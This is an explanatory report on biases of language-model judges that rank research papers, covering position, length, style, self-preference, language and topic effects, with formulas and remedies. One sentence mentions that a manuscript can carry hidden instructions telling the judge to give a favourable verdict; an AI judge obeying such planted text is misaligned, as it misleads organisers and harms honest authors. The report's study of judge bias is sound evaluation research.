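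| Stronger paper's lead | Same paper twice | First place twice | Second place twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 53.6% | 38.6% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 73.8% | 21.8% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 3.9% | 0.8% |

The share of changed answers falls from 57% to 5% as the lead grows, yet first place always gets about five times as many of them as second place. The ratio is e^2*b*, whatever the lead, which gives a quick estimate of the bias:

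*b* = ½ × ln(times first place won twice / times second place won twice).

Position consistency depends on the test pairs as well as the judge, so a judge can look consistent simply because the pairs were easy. The split between first and second position among answers that change when the order is swapped is a better measure of the bias itself, though it is unreliable when few answers change.

Two early studies fit this pattern. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice and asked judges to compare the two nearly identical answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of questions. *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the same questions but paired answers from different chatbots. GPT-4's consistency was 93% when the prompt asked directly which answer was better.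 The prompts also differed between the studies, so the wider gaps between the answers may not explain the whole increase. Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues that also found that order sensitivity varied with the difficulty of the comparison.

### How strong the bias is

In the test by Zheng and colleagues, the judges could also call a tie. Their verdicts divided as follows:

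| Judge | Same verdict twice | Favoured first place | Favoured second place | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The formula gives GPT-4 an order term of about 0.9. The models in the table are long out of date, and nearly identical answers are the hardest case, so the table is mostly of historical interest.

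A test closer to research papers comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*. They extracted the main hypothesis from each of 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines and had language models write 15 rival hypotheses for each one. Judges then had to pick the published hypothesis over each rival, in both orders. Of 11 models, these five show the range:

| Judge | Right twice | Changed its answer | Wrong twice |
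|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.7% | 19.2% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 21.8% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.2% | 39.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 61.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | 91.7% | 2.5% |

Liu, Yang and colleagues report that many of the models strongly preferred the first position, but they don't give the split between first and second, so some of the changes could be noise. Noise alone can hardly explain changes on 91.7% of pairs, because a judge that tossed a coin for every answer would change on only 50%.

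A model that changes its answer less often when the order is reversed isn't always more accurate. Llama-3.1-70B did so less than half as often as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but mostly because it picked the wrong hypothesis in both orders. Over the whole test, its accuracy was 38% and the smaller model's was 56%.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, give the split for three more recent judges, which compared summaries of the same source text. They set the models' temperature to zero to keep random variation low. Their formula applies the bias to both options at once, so the last column doubles their published values to put them on the same scale as *b*:

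| Judge | Changed verdicts | First place twice | Second place twice | Order term *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | −4.70 |

All three judges tended to favour the paper presented second, but to very different degrees. The estimated preference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is compatible with zero, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always favoured the second paper when it changed its verdict. *BayesJudge* uses 1,000 pairs from this dataset in another analysis. If the judges also saw 1,000 pairs here, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on about 91% of them.

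The quick formula gives −1.16 for GPT-4o mini, very close to the fitted −1.14. It gives −3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but this estimate depends on only one case in which the first position won both times, and one or two more such cases would change it a lot.

### Which place a judge favours

Models differ in which position they favour, and the same model's preference may also vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave most of its votes to the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions, but in BayesJudge it strongly favoured the summary shown second. The later GPT-4.1 mini favoured the first answer on 17 of the 29 questions, which is compatible with no overall bias. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgements of chatbot answers from 21 judges and found order effects that differed in size and direction.

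Language models read text from left to right, with each prediction depending on what came before. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the preference for first place to this, and Zheng and colleagues suspected either this or something in the training data. Left-to-right reading can explain why order matters, but the judges that favour second place also read this way, so something else must help to determine which position a judge prefers.

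Some apparent position bias is a preference for a label. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first position on 11% of questions, down from 75%, and the second on 29%. It had apparently preferred the name "Assistant A". A prompt that calls its papers "Paper A" and "Paper B" could have the same problem, and swapping the texts but not the labels can't show whether the model prefers a position or a label.

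### Evidence from research papers

CNPE presented the paper with the smaller identification number first in its comparisons. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* reports a clear correlation between identification number and rank before training and no significant correlation afterwards.

A paper's identification number does not indicate its quality, so the original correlation is good evidence of bias. The correlation's disappearance is harder to interpret, because it means only that the model no longer favoured one position on average. The same result would occur if the model favoured the first position on some pairs and the second on others, or if it changed its answers at random.

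SciJudge's results suggest that training can also make individual answers more consistent when the order of the papers is reversed. Assuming its smallest version was right about half the time before training, it changed its answer on about 89% of pairs, compared with at most 38% after training.

Both models read only titles and abstracts. Full papers may be harder to judge, because the model has to compare a passage near the start of the prompt with one thousands of words later. Li and colleagues argue that long and intricate texts are difficult for both people and language models to compare consistently. A conference planning to use full papers would therefore need to test the model on them, with each pair shown in both orders.

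### Random and balanced order

One remedy that needs no extra model calls is to choose the order of each pair at random, so that no paper has an advantage on average. Some papers will still come first more often than others by chance. In 40 comparisons, a paper comes first 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. For a judge with *b* = 0.8, a paper that comes first 26 times against equal opponents wins about 2.3 more comparisons on average than if it had come first 20 times.

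A program can prevent this at no cost by scheduling every paper to come first in exactly half of its comparisons. The benefit grows quickly with the bias. This table estimates how many comparisons a ranking needs to separate two nearly equal papers as reliably as an unbiased judge would:

| Size of order term | Random order | Exactly balanced order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 1.02 times as many | 1.01 times as many |
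| 0.8 (worked example) | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| 1.14 (GPT-4o mini) | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| 4.70 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 780 | 28 |

The estimates assume that the bias is the same for every pair, and the three named judges showed these biases on summaries, so their figures for papers could be quite different. For most of these judges, balancing the order leaves only a modest loss. Balancing is not enough for a judge with a bias term of 4.7, which picks the position it favours in 99% of close pairs, so nearly all of its answers on those pairs give no information about the papers.

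### Judging every pair twice

Showing each pair in both orders also balances the order, but it doubles the cost. For the 1,000 papers in Epstein and colleagues' test, the cost would rise from about $120 to about $240.

When the goal is a ranking, the money needed to judge each pair twice is usually better spent on new pairs. With 40 comparisons, a paper can face 20 opponents in both orders or 40 opponents once each, and either way it can be shown first exactly 20 times. Facing 40 opponents also makes its rank depend less on which opponents it happens to get. Judging a pair in both orders makes more sense when the result of that particular pair matters, for example when two papers compete for the last place at a conference. It is also the simplest way to measure order bias, and a few hundred repeated pairs may be enough for that.

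When each pair is judged in both orders, the ranking method needs a rule for answers that change. Zheng and colleagues counted them as ties, so a paper won only if the judge preferred it in both orders. This rule is cautious, but it can leave very few pairs with a winner. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, 92% of the hypothesis pairs in *ResearchBench* would have been ties.

Calling a tie also discards information. Suppose the percentages in the worked example are the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. When A is presented first, the model assigns A 78.6% and chooses A. When A is presented second, it assigns B 57.4% and chooses B. The two written answers cancel out, but the model assigned a much higher probability to A in the first case than to B in the second, so A wins with an average probability of 60.6%.

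Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and counted ties as half right. On RewardBench, a standard set of such pairs, accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the model's two final choices and 73.1% when they combined its probabilities first and then chose. On a second set, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 78.1%.

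For a small model with a strong bias, most of the apparent failure came from discarding the strength of its preferences. The method needs the model's output probabilities. It also picks a winner in cases that are uncertain, and a measure that penalises confident mistakes got slightly worse on RewardBench, from 0.240 to 0.265 (lower is better).

Asking the model to reason before it answers leaves less variation in its probabilities to combine, because the reasoning tends to commit the model to one option. On RewardBench, the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that severe position bias was more common with reasoning. Xu and colleagues found the opposite, so the effect may depend on the model and on how a study defines the bias. The effect of reasoning matters for paper ranking because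 several prompts, including Zhang and colleagues' prompt for ICLR papers, have the model write short reviews before it chooses.

### Estimating the order term

A program can also estimate *b* by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons with the order term included, then remove its effect by ranking the papers by their strength scores alone. Cai and colleagues do this separately for each judge, because each has its own bias.

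The method doesn't require every pair to appear in both orders. Suppose three papers are equally strong and the judge has *b* = 0.8. The program compares papers 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3, always showing the lower-numbered paper first. The paper shown first wins 69% of the time in each pair, a lead of 0.8 on the model's scale. If strength alone explained these results, paper 1 would lead paper 2 by 0.8 and paper 2 would lead paper 3 by 0.8, so paper 1 would lead paper 3 by 1.6. The judge's answers show a lead of only 0.8. Only equal strengths and an order term of 0.8 fit all three results.

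If a program always puts a new submission first and an older reference paper second, no amount of data can distinguish a preference for first place from new submissions that are all a little better. Cai and colleagues give a general test for such cases, but if the comparisons connect all the papers, showing even one pair in both orders fixes the problem.

Correcting for presentation order takes no extra model calls. In simulations with four judges, the typical error in the estimated order terms fell from 0.37 with 400 comparisons to 0.11 with 12,800, while ignoring order left an error of 0.68. For a pool of 1,000 papers, 20,000 comparisons in random order should be ample, since each judge has only one order term. If the statistical model is right, the correction also removes the effect of a paper happening to come first more often than others, so random order works about as well as exact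 balance.

Cai and colleagues also tested the method on real judgements of chatbot answers. For the five judges most sensitive to order, they kept nearly all the judgements made in one order but only 5% of those made in the other. They then added eight artificial judges that picked the answer shown first 90% of the time. Methods that ignored order became worse at predicting human preferences, while the versions with an order term stayed stable.

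The weak point is assuming that a judge has the same bias on every pair. For papers, the bias could easily depend on their length or on how similar they are. When Cai and colleagues let the bias vary widely between pairs in a simulation, Kendall's tau between the estimated and true rankings fell from about 0.97 to 0.93, which was still better than ignoring order. But their datasets contained at most 20 chatbots, with dozens of comparisons for a typical pair, whereas a pair of conference papers might be compared only once or never.

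Combining several judges cancels the bias less reliably. Zhang, Meng and colleagues suggest that judges with opposing biases can offset one another, but all three of their judges tended to favour the paper shown second.

### Changing the prompt or the model

Including a few worked examples in the prompt can make a judge more consistent. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three examples, one in which the first answer was better, one in which the second was better, and one tie. Its consistency on nearly identical answers rose from 65% to 77.5%, but the longer prompts cost four times as much, and examples using research papers would be far longer. Zheng and colleagues also caution that the examples may introduce new biases and that greater consistency may not bring greater accuracy.

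Li and colleagues' program cuts both answers into the same number of pieces and alternates them, so that the judge reads the opening of one, then the opening of the other, and so on. If the verdict still changes when the answers are swapped, the program looks for cuts that line up similar content and tries again. With a prompt that asked directly for the better answer, consistency rose from 28% to 83% for Claude 2 and from 93% to 97% for GPT-4.

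Part of this gain comes from the second attempt, since a judge that gets another chance to give consistent verdicts will do so more often. Li and colleagues also found better agreement with five human participants, so the gain isn't only an artefact. For papers, the program could place the two methods sections together and then the two sets of results. It would need testing whether a model can still follow each paper's argument when the sections alternate.

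Training a judge to ignore order takes more work up front, but the trained judge then needs no extra calls. It works only if position doesn't predict the right answer in the training pairs. If the stronger paper comes first in half of them, a model that always picks the first paper is rewarded half the time and can improve only by using the text. If the stronger paper usually comes first, training teaches the bias. Even then, training may not remove the bias. *JudgeLM* (2023), an early fine-tuned judge, still preferred the first answer. *FairJudge* (2026) targets the problem more directly by altering a comparison in ways that don't affect its meaning and training the judge to prefer the right verdict over a wrong one despite the change.

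Of the remedies here, only scoring each paper separately eliminates position bias. It may reduce accuracy only slightly, because in Zhao and colleagues' test GPT-5-mini did almost as well at scoring papers as at comparing them.

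## Preferences for length, style and machine-written text

A judge can also favour a paper for features that have little to do with its quality, regardless of where the paper appears in the prompt. Of these features, researchers have studied length the most.

### When a preference for length is a bias

Zheng and colleagues define verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate. A judge that usually picks the longer of two papers may not have this bias, because the longer paper may contain more experiments or a proof that the other leaves out.

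Human experts lean towards length too. Chen and colleagues measured this for the research proposals in *Ideation Arena*, using only comparisons between AI systems whose Elo ratings were within 100 points of each other. The longer proposal won this often:

| Criterion | Experts | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Feasibility | 56.5% | 50.9% |
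| Significance | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 58.1% |

On overall quality, the experts' preference was about two thirds as large as the models' (5.8 points above 50%, compared with 8.9). The models' preference was stronger than the experts' on novelty and significance, but weaker on feasibility.

Even the experts' preference for longer proposals may not be a bias. A system rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time, so if the stronger systems wrote more, longer proposals would win more than half of these comparisons. Chen and colleagues also describe many of the weakest systems' proposals as brief overviews without formulas or experimental plans, so the experts had a good reason to prefer longer ones.

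### Three ways to test for it

A padding test makes a text longer without adding content. If the judge prefers the padded version, the extra length must have caused the preference. But the test shows only how a judge reacts to filler, and real papers rarely differ in filler alone.

Comparing the judge with experts works on real texts. *Ideation Arena* does this with the rates above, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) has a simple measure for any set of labelled pairs:

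length bias = accuracy when the longer text is better − accuracy when the shorter text is better.

If a judge is right on 80% of pairs in which the longer paper is stronger and 60% of pairs in which the shorter one is, its length bias is +20 points. A judge that always picks the longer paper scores +100. This test treats the experts' labels as correct, so if the experts overvalue length, a judge that copies them will look unbiased.

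The last method adjusts for length statistically. Chen and colleagues add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₐ − θᵦ + β × ln(*L*ₐ/*L*ᵦ))),

where *L* is the length of each text and β is the strength of the preference for length. Suppose A has 12,000 words, B has 6,000, β is 0.5 and the judge picks A 60% of the time. A's total lead on the model's scale is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Length accounts for 0.5 × ln(2), or 0.35, which leaves a lead of 0.06. With equal lengths, A would win only about 51% of the time. If A had 18,000 words and still won 60%, length would account for 0.55 and B would come out ahead.

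The model can estimate β in *Ideation Arena* because each AI system wrote many proposals of different lengths. If a system wins more often when its proposal is longer than usual, β is positive. A conference paper has only one length, so when the model ranks individual papers, it can't separate a paper's strength from a reward for its length. Lowering β by 0.5 and adding 0.5 × ln(*L*) to every paper's score would give exactly the same probabilities. Position bias can still be estimated, since the same paper can appear in both places. To adjust a ranking of papers for length, researchers need additional information, such as reference labels or shortened versions of the same papers.

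Adjusting for length can also remove credit that a longer text deserves. Chen and colleagues applied this adjustment to the experts' votes, and the adjusted rankings correlated with the originals at 0.75 to 0.88. The ranking for specificity changed most, even though specific proposals have to be longer to fit in the details.

### Evidence from short answers

In an early test from 2023, Zheng and colleagues checked whether language models prefer padded answers. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2. All three models rated identical answers as a tie.

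AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard with an LLM judge, gained a length-controlled version in 2024. It estimates how often a chatbot would beat a baseline model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites this work among the evidence that GPT-4 favoured longer answers of comparable quality. But it also describes a 2024 analysis that attributed the success of longer answers mainly to the extra information in them.

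Results for more recent judges are mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias close to zero (below 0.011) for all 21 of its judges on a standard set of chatbot questions, but warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on padded answers and found large differences between them. Three judges favoured the longer version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, every judge preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore tell filler from content, at least in short texts.

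The preference can also run the other way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots, on solutions to school mathematics problems. A language model rewrote the solutions to be two to three times longer. The last column applies the length-bias formula:

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Length bias |
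|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

Only DeBERTa, the oldest design of the five, did better when the correct solution was the long one.

### Evidence from full papers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from chatbot answers and worked solutions, most of them far shorter than a research paper. The few results on full papers differ on the direction of the preference. In *MMReview* (2025), a test of LLM reviewers in several disciplines, the models gave longer manuscripts higher scores, whether reading them as text or as page images. Human reviewers' scores didn't follow this pattern.

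Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, found a weak effect in the opposite direction. They had four models rate 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions and subtracted the mean human rating from each model's rating. They then compared the third of papers with the most of each feature with the third that had the least, adjusting for research area, author characteristics and a prediction of the human rating from the paper's text. The differences in rating points were:

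| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of main text | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Appendix as share of paper | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| Density of formulas | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| Length of title | +0.91 | +0.83 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

Compared with human reviewers, the models gave slightly lower ratings to papers with long main texts or large appendices, though three of these eight differences are too small to distinguish from zero. Title length has by far the largest effect in the table, and it is hard to see why a longer title should raise the models' ratings, relative to the reviewers', by most of a point. Long titles may be more common on a kind of paper that models rate generously or reviewers rate harshly. Having the models rate the same papers with only the titles changed would show whether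 the title itself is responsible.

*MMReview* compares average scores across papers that may differ in many ways besides length, which could explain why its result is in the opposite direction. Neither study changed a paper's length while keeping its content the same, and in both, the models rated papers instead of comparing them in pairs. So it is still unclear how strongly length affects pairwise judgements of full papers.

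### Page limits and what can replace length

A judge has less opportunity to favour length in conference papers, because computer science conferences usually limit the number of pages. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) notes that longer papers therefore probably have more material in their appendices. The data from Qin and colleagues fit this. In the seven research areas they describe, the standard deviation of length was 11% to 13% of the average for the main text and 31% to 40% for the whole document.

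If β is 0.5, as in the worked example, a paper whose main text is 13% longer than that of an equally strong rival would win 51.5% of their comparisons. If its whole document were 40% longer, it would win 54%. But a judge that reads only the first ten pages, like the one Epstein and colleagues used, misses most of the 40% difference.

Authors can add experiments even under a page limit. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that language models criticized papers for having too few comparisons with existing methods more often than human reviewers did, while humans put more emphasis on computing costs. A paper with many small comparisons may therefore do better with an LLM judge than with people. The comparisons are evidence, so favoring such a paper isn't necessarily a mistake, but a judge might count them without checking whether they are fair.

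Figures may have a similar effect. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), adding the figures to a paper's text raised the average score Qwen2.5-VL gave by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Scores rose in every group of papers, including clear rejections, so the model may have given papers credit just for having figures. The gain was only 0.1 to 0.2 points for a second model, Pixtral-Large. If both papers in a pair come with figures, much of this effect should cancel out.

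The best evidence on style comes from *Style over Substance?* by Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026). They had Claude Opus 5 write a more confident and a more cautious version of 504 full papers from ICLR 2026, with instructions not to change the scientific content. In the cautious version, for example, a task that "is challenging" became one that "appears challenging". Six language models then reviewed the versions one at a time and consistently favoured the confident wording.

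Some of that preference may be a penalty for excessive caution. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious versions had 13.6, so the cautious versions moved much further from normal academic writing. Heavy hedging can also weaken a claim. On an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing the hedging and emphatic expressions raised the cautious versions' score to 0.935, so the hedges explain just over half of the gap.

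Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't test pairwise comparison. It may strengthen the effect, as it strengthened the effect of an authoritative tone in Jeong and colleagues' tests. A manuscript can also contain text aimed at the judge, such as hidden instructions to give a favourable verdict.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text or that of a similar model. In early tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's answers won 10% more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and Claude-v1's answers won 25% more often when Claude-v1 was the judge. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to show self-preference.

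Later measurements of self-preference vary widely between models. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge their own and each other's answers, then compared each model's rating of itself with the average rating from the others. On a standard set of difficult questions, GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did, while the small Chinese model GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of questions, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%.

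Zhang, Wang and colleagues adjust every judge's Elo ratings towards the average of all the judges. On the second set, this narrowed the range to between −15% and +4% and raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. But they acknowledge that their method could reinforce a preference shared by most of the judges, such as one for long answers, because the average would reflect it too.

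One explanation for self-preference is that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = e^−(average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token before seeing it. If every token in a passage had a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, and if every token had a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model because it is made of words the model considered likely. A judge could therefore favour its own text without recognising it.

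Predictability seems to explain only part of what judges prefer. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured its effect for short answers to multiple-choice questions, using perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. If judges do prefer text they find predictable, using a judge from a different company offers only partial protection, because models trained on similar text will tend to find the same writing predictable.

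### Comparing machine-written papers with human ones

If a research group uses an LLM judge to choose between its staff's proposals and a model's, self-preference could decide the result. Even a mild bias would visibly change the top of a ranking. Suppose half the papers in a pool are machine-written, the two halves are equally good, and papers' strengths have a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If a machine-written paper wins 60% of comparisons with a human-written paper of the same quality, machine-written papers would make up about two thirds of the top tenth.

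*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a larger imbalance. With language models as reviewers, LLM-written papers won 66% of head-to-head comparisons and human-written ones won 26%, with the rest tied. Average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94. The LLM-written papers could have been better, so the win rate alone doesn't prove bias. A fair test for bias needs an independent measure of quality, such as blind reviews by experts.

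*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) shows the importance of controlling for quality. The researchers analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and called a text LLM-assisted if the share was above 15%. At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviews were more generous than human ones by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for LLM-assisted papers. The larger gap for LLM-assisted papers looks like favouritism.

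When Sharma and colleagues compared the two kinds of review for the same paper, the extra leniency towards LLM-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, too small to distinguish clearly from zero. They explain that LLM-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that weak papers are more often LLM-assisted. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of papers that a human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, compared with 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher.

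Human reviewers gave human-written papers an average of 5.12 and LLM-assisted papers 4.15. A judge that gave every paper 6.5 would rate human-written papers 1.38 points higher than people did, and LLM-assisted papers 2.35 points higher. It would seem to favour LLM-assisted papers by almost a full point, even though it gives both kinds the same score. GPT-4o behaved much like this when it wrote reviews by itself, since nearly all its ratings were between 6 and 7.

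These results don't contradict *LLM-REVal*, because a model wrote the whole of each machine-written paper in that study but may only have polished the sentences in an LLM-assisted paper. As a precaution, the same model can rewrite both papers in the same format before the comparison, as *LigBench* does with research ideas. This reduces differences in style but may also lose details that matter.

### Language

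Judges also score the same content differently depending on its language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had models score the same chatbot answers in 23 languages on a scale from 1 to 5. Average scores differed by up to about half a point between languages. Answers in languages with less text on the web tended to score higher, with Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom.

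Pairwise accuracy can't reveal this problem if both texts in each pair are in the same language. Suppose a judge gives a good and a weak answer scores of 3.5 and 3.0 in English, and 4.0 and 3.5 in Hindi. It orders both pairs correctly, but with a cut-off of 3.5 it accepts the weak answer in Hindi and rejects it in English. In the tests by Zhou, Resck and colleagues, some judges had a pairwise accuracy above 90%, yet the share of answers above a common cut-off differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

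Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that most models favoured English when the two answers in a pair were in different languages, even though the prompt told them to ignore language. They also cite earlier studies in which less common languages received lower scores, so the direction of the bias isn't settled even when answers are scored separately. Qin and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Chinese-language research in the humanities and social sciences, in which two models had opposite language preferences.

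ICLR papers are in English, so a more relevant question is whether judges penalize non-native writing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in two grammatically correct styles, one typical of native speakers and the other of non-native speakers. The difference in style affected judges much less than confident wording did, and the effect varied between models. Qin and colleagues found adjusted differences of less than 0.07 points between papers with more and fewer authors from English-speaking countries.

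Human reviews also show bias related to the language a paper studies. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) used a model to look for this bias in reviews of language-processing research. The model flagged 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, and 0.4% of reviews of papers on English. More than two thirds of the flagged reviews of non-English papers were biased against the paper. If a test uses these reviewers' scores as the reference label, a judge that shares their bias will appear more accurate than one that doesn't.

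## Preferences for topics, familiar ideas and prestigious institutions

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a judge is right but doesn't show which papers benefit from its mistakes. If most of the mistakes favour one kind of paper, a fairly accurate judge can still change which papers a conference accepts.

Suppose a conference will accept two of six papers, three on theory (T1 to T3) and three on applications (A1 to A3). The reference label and two judges rank them like this:

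| Place | Reference label | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | T1 | A1 |
| 2 | A1 | A1 | A2 |
| 3 | T2 | T3 | T1 |
| 4 | A2 | A3 | T2 |
| 5 | T3 | T2 | A3 |
| 6 | A3 | A2 | T3 |

Both judges order 11 of the 15 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 73%. One of judge X's four mistakes favours theory, one favours applications, and two are between papers of the same kind. Judge X accepts T1 and A1, the same papers as the label. All four of judge Y's mistakes put an applied paper above a theory paper, so it accepts A1 and A2 and no theory papers.

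In a large pool, a strong bias against one field may barely reduce overall accuracy. ICLR 2024 had 20 research areas. If an area has 5% of the papers, only 9.5% of random pairs contain exactly one paper from it. A judge that was 20 percentage points less accurate on those pairs would lose about 2 points overall.

### Theory and applied work

Zhang and colleagues compared the share of papers that GPT-4o mini's ranking accepted in each research area with the share that ICLR accepted. These areas had some of the largest differences:

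| Area | Model, 2024 | ICLR, 2024 | Model, 2023 | ICLR, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 56% | 32% | 53% | 36% |
| Societal considerations | 51% | 30% | 51% | 25% |
| Optimisation | 12% | 31% | – | – |
| Learning theory | 12% | 50% | 10% | 43% |

If scores within each area follow bell curves of equal width, the 2024 rates imply that a randomly chosen robotics paper ranks above a randomly chosen learning theory paper 83% of the time in the model's ranking, but only 37% in the conference's.

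Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may favor applications because the web text used to train them contains a lot of practical material, and that the models may struggle with difficult mathematics. The prompt may also have contributed, because it listed practical implications among its criteria. The conversion from PDF to text can garble formulas, which may have contributed too. Reviewers may also be generous to theory papers, since ICLR accepted 50% of learning theory papers and 31% of papers overall. Acceptance rates can't separate these explanations, because each would produce the same gap.

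Other studies give some support to the mathematical explanation. Qin and colleagues found that models rated papers dense in formulas slightly lower, relative to human reviewers, even after accounting for research area. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports fairly close agreement between model and human ratings in reinforcement learning, applications and general machine learning. It suggests that theoretical papers can depend on subtle proofs that models can't reliably verify, though a difference in ratings doesn't test proof-checking directly.

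A general bias against theory seems less likely. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that, in clinical medicine, GPT-4o mini gave relatively high scores to theoretical biology, such as genetics, and lower ones to studies with patients. This is possibly because biology papers state their originality openly, while clinical research often aims for robustness and benefits to society. Genetics papers contain few long proofs, so the model could still be weak at mathematics.

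It would be useful to repeat the comparisons with a model that is much better at mathematics than GPT-4o mini. If learning theory still did badly, GPT-4o mini's weakness in mathematics would probably not be the main cause.

### Similarity to other papers

To measure how familiar a paper's topic was, Zhang and colleagues used an OpenAI program that turns abstracts into vectors, or lists of numbers, which are close together when the abstracts have similar meanings. For each paper, they calculated the distance to its nearest neighbour among the other abstracts at the same conference. At every conference they examined, the papers the language model placed in the top tiers had closer neighbours on average than those reviewers placed there.

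They interpret this as a possible bias against novel topics. But the distance measures how crowded a topic is, not how new an idea is. A proof that settles a famous question may have an abstract much like those of earlier attempts, and a muddled paper on an obscure subject may have no close neighbours.

The model's preference for certain areas could also produce this result. Papers in an area with many submissions usually have closer neighbours, so a judge that favours large areas will seem to favour familiar ideas. Comparing distances within each area would help to separate the two preferences.

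Pairwise comparison may itself put unusual papers at a disadvantage. The model sees only two papers at a time, so it can't tell when one of them is among forty submissions on the same subject. A reviewer who has read several of those submissions may be less impressed by another.

### Where the selected papers come from

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the institution of each top-tier paper's first author. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

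*G* = Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*),

where *x* is the number of papers from each institution, *n* is the number of institutions, *m* is the average number of papers, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of institutions. If four institutions have 2, 2, 3 and 3 papers, *G* is 0.10. If they have 1, 1, 1 and 7, it is 0.45. The coefficient was higher for the model's selection than for the reviewers' at every conference.

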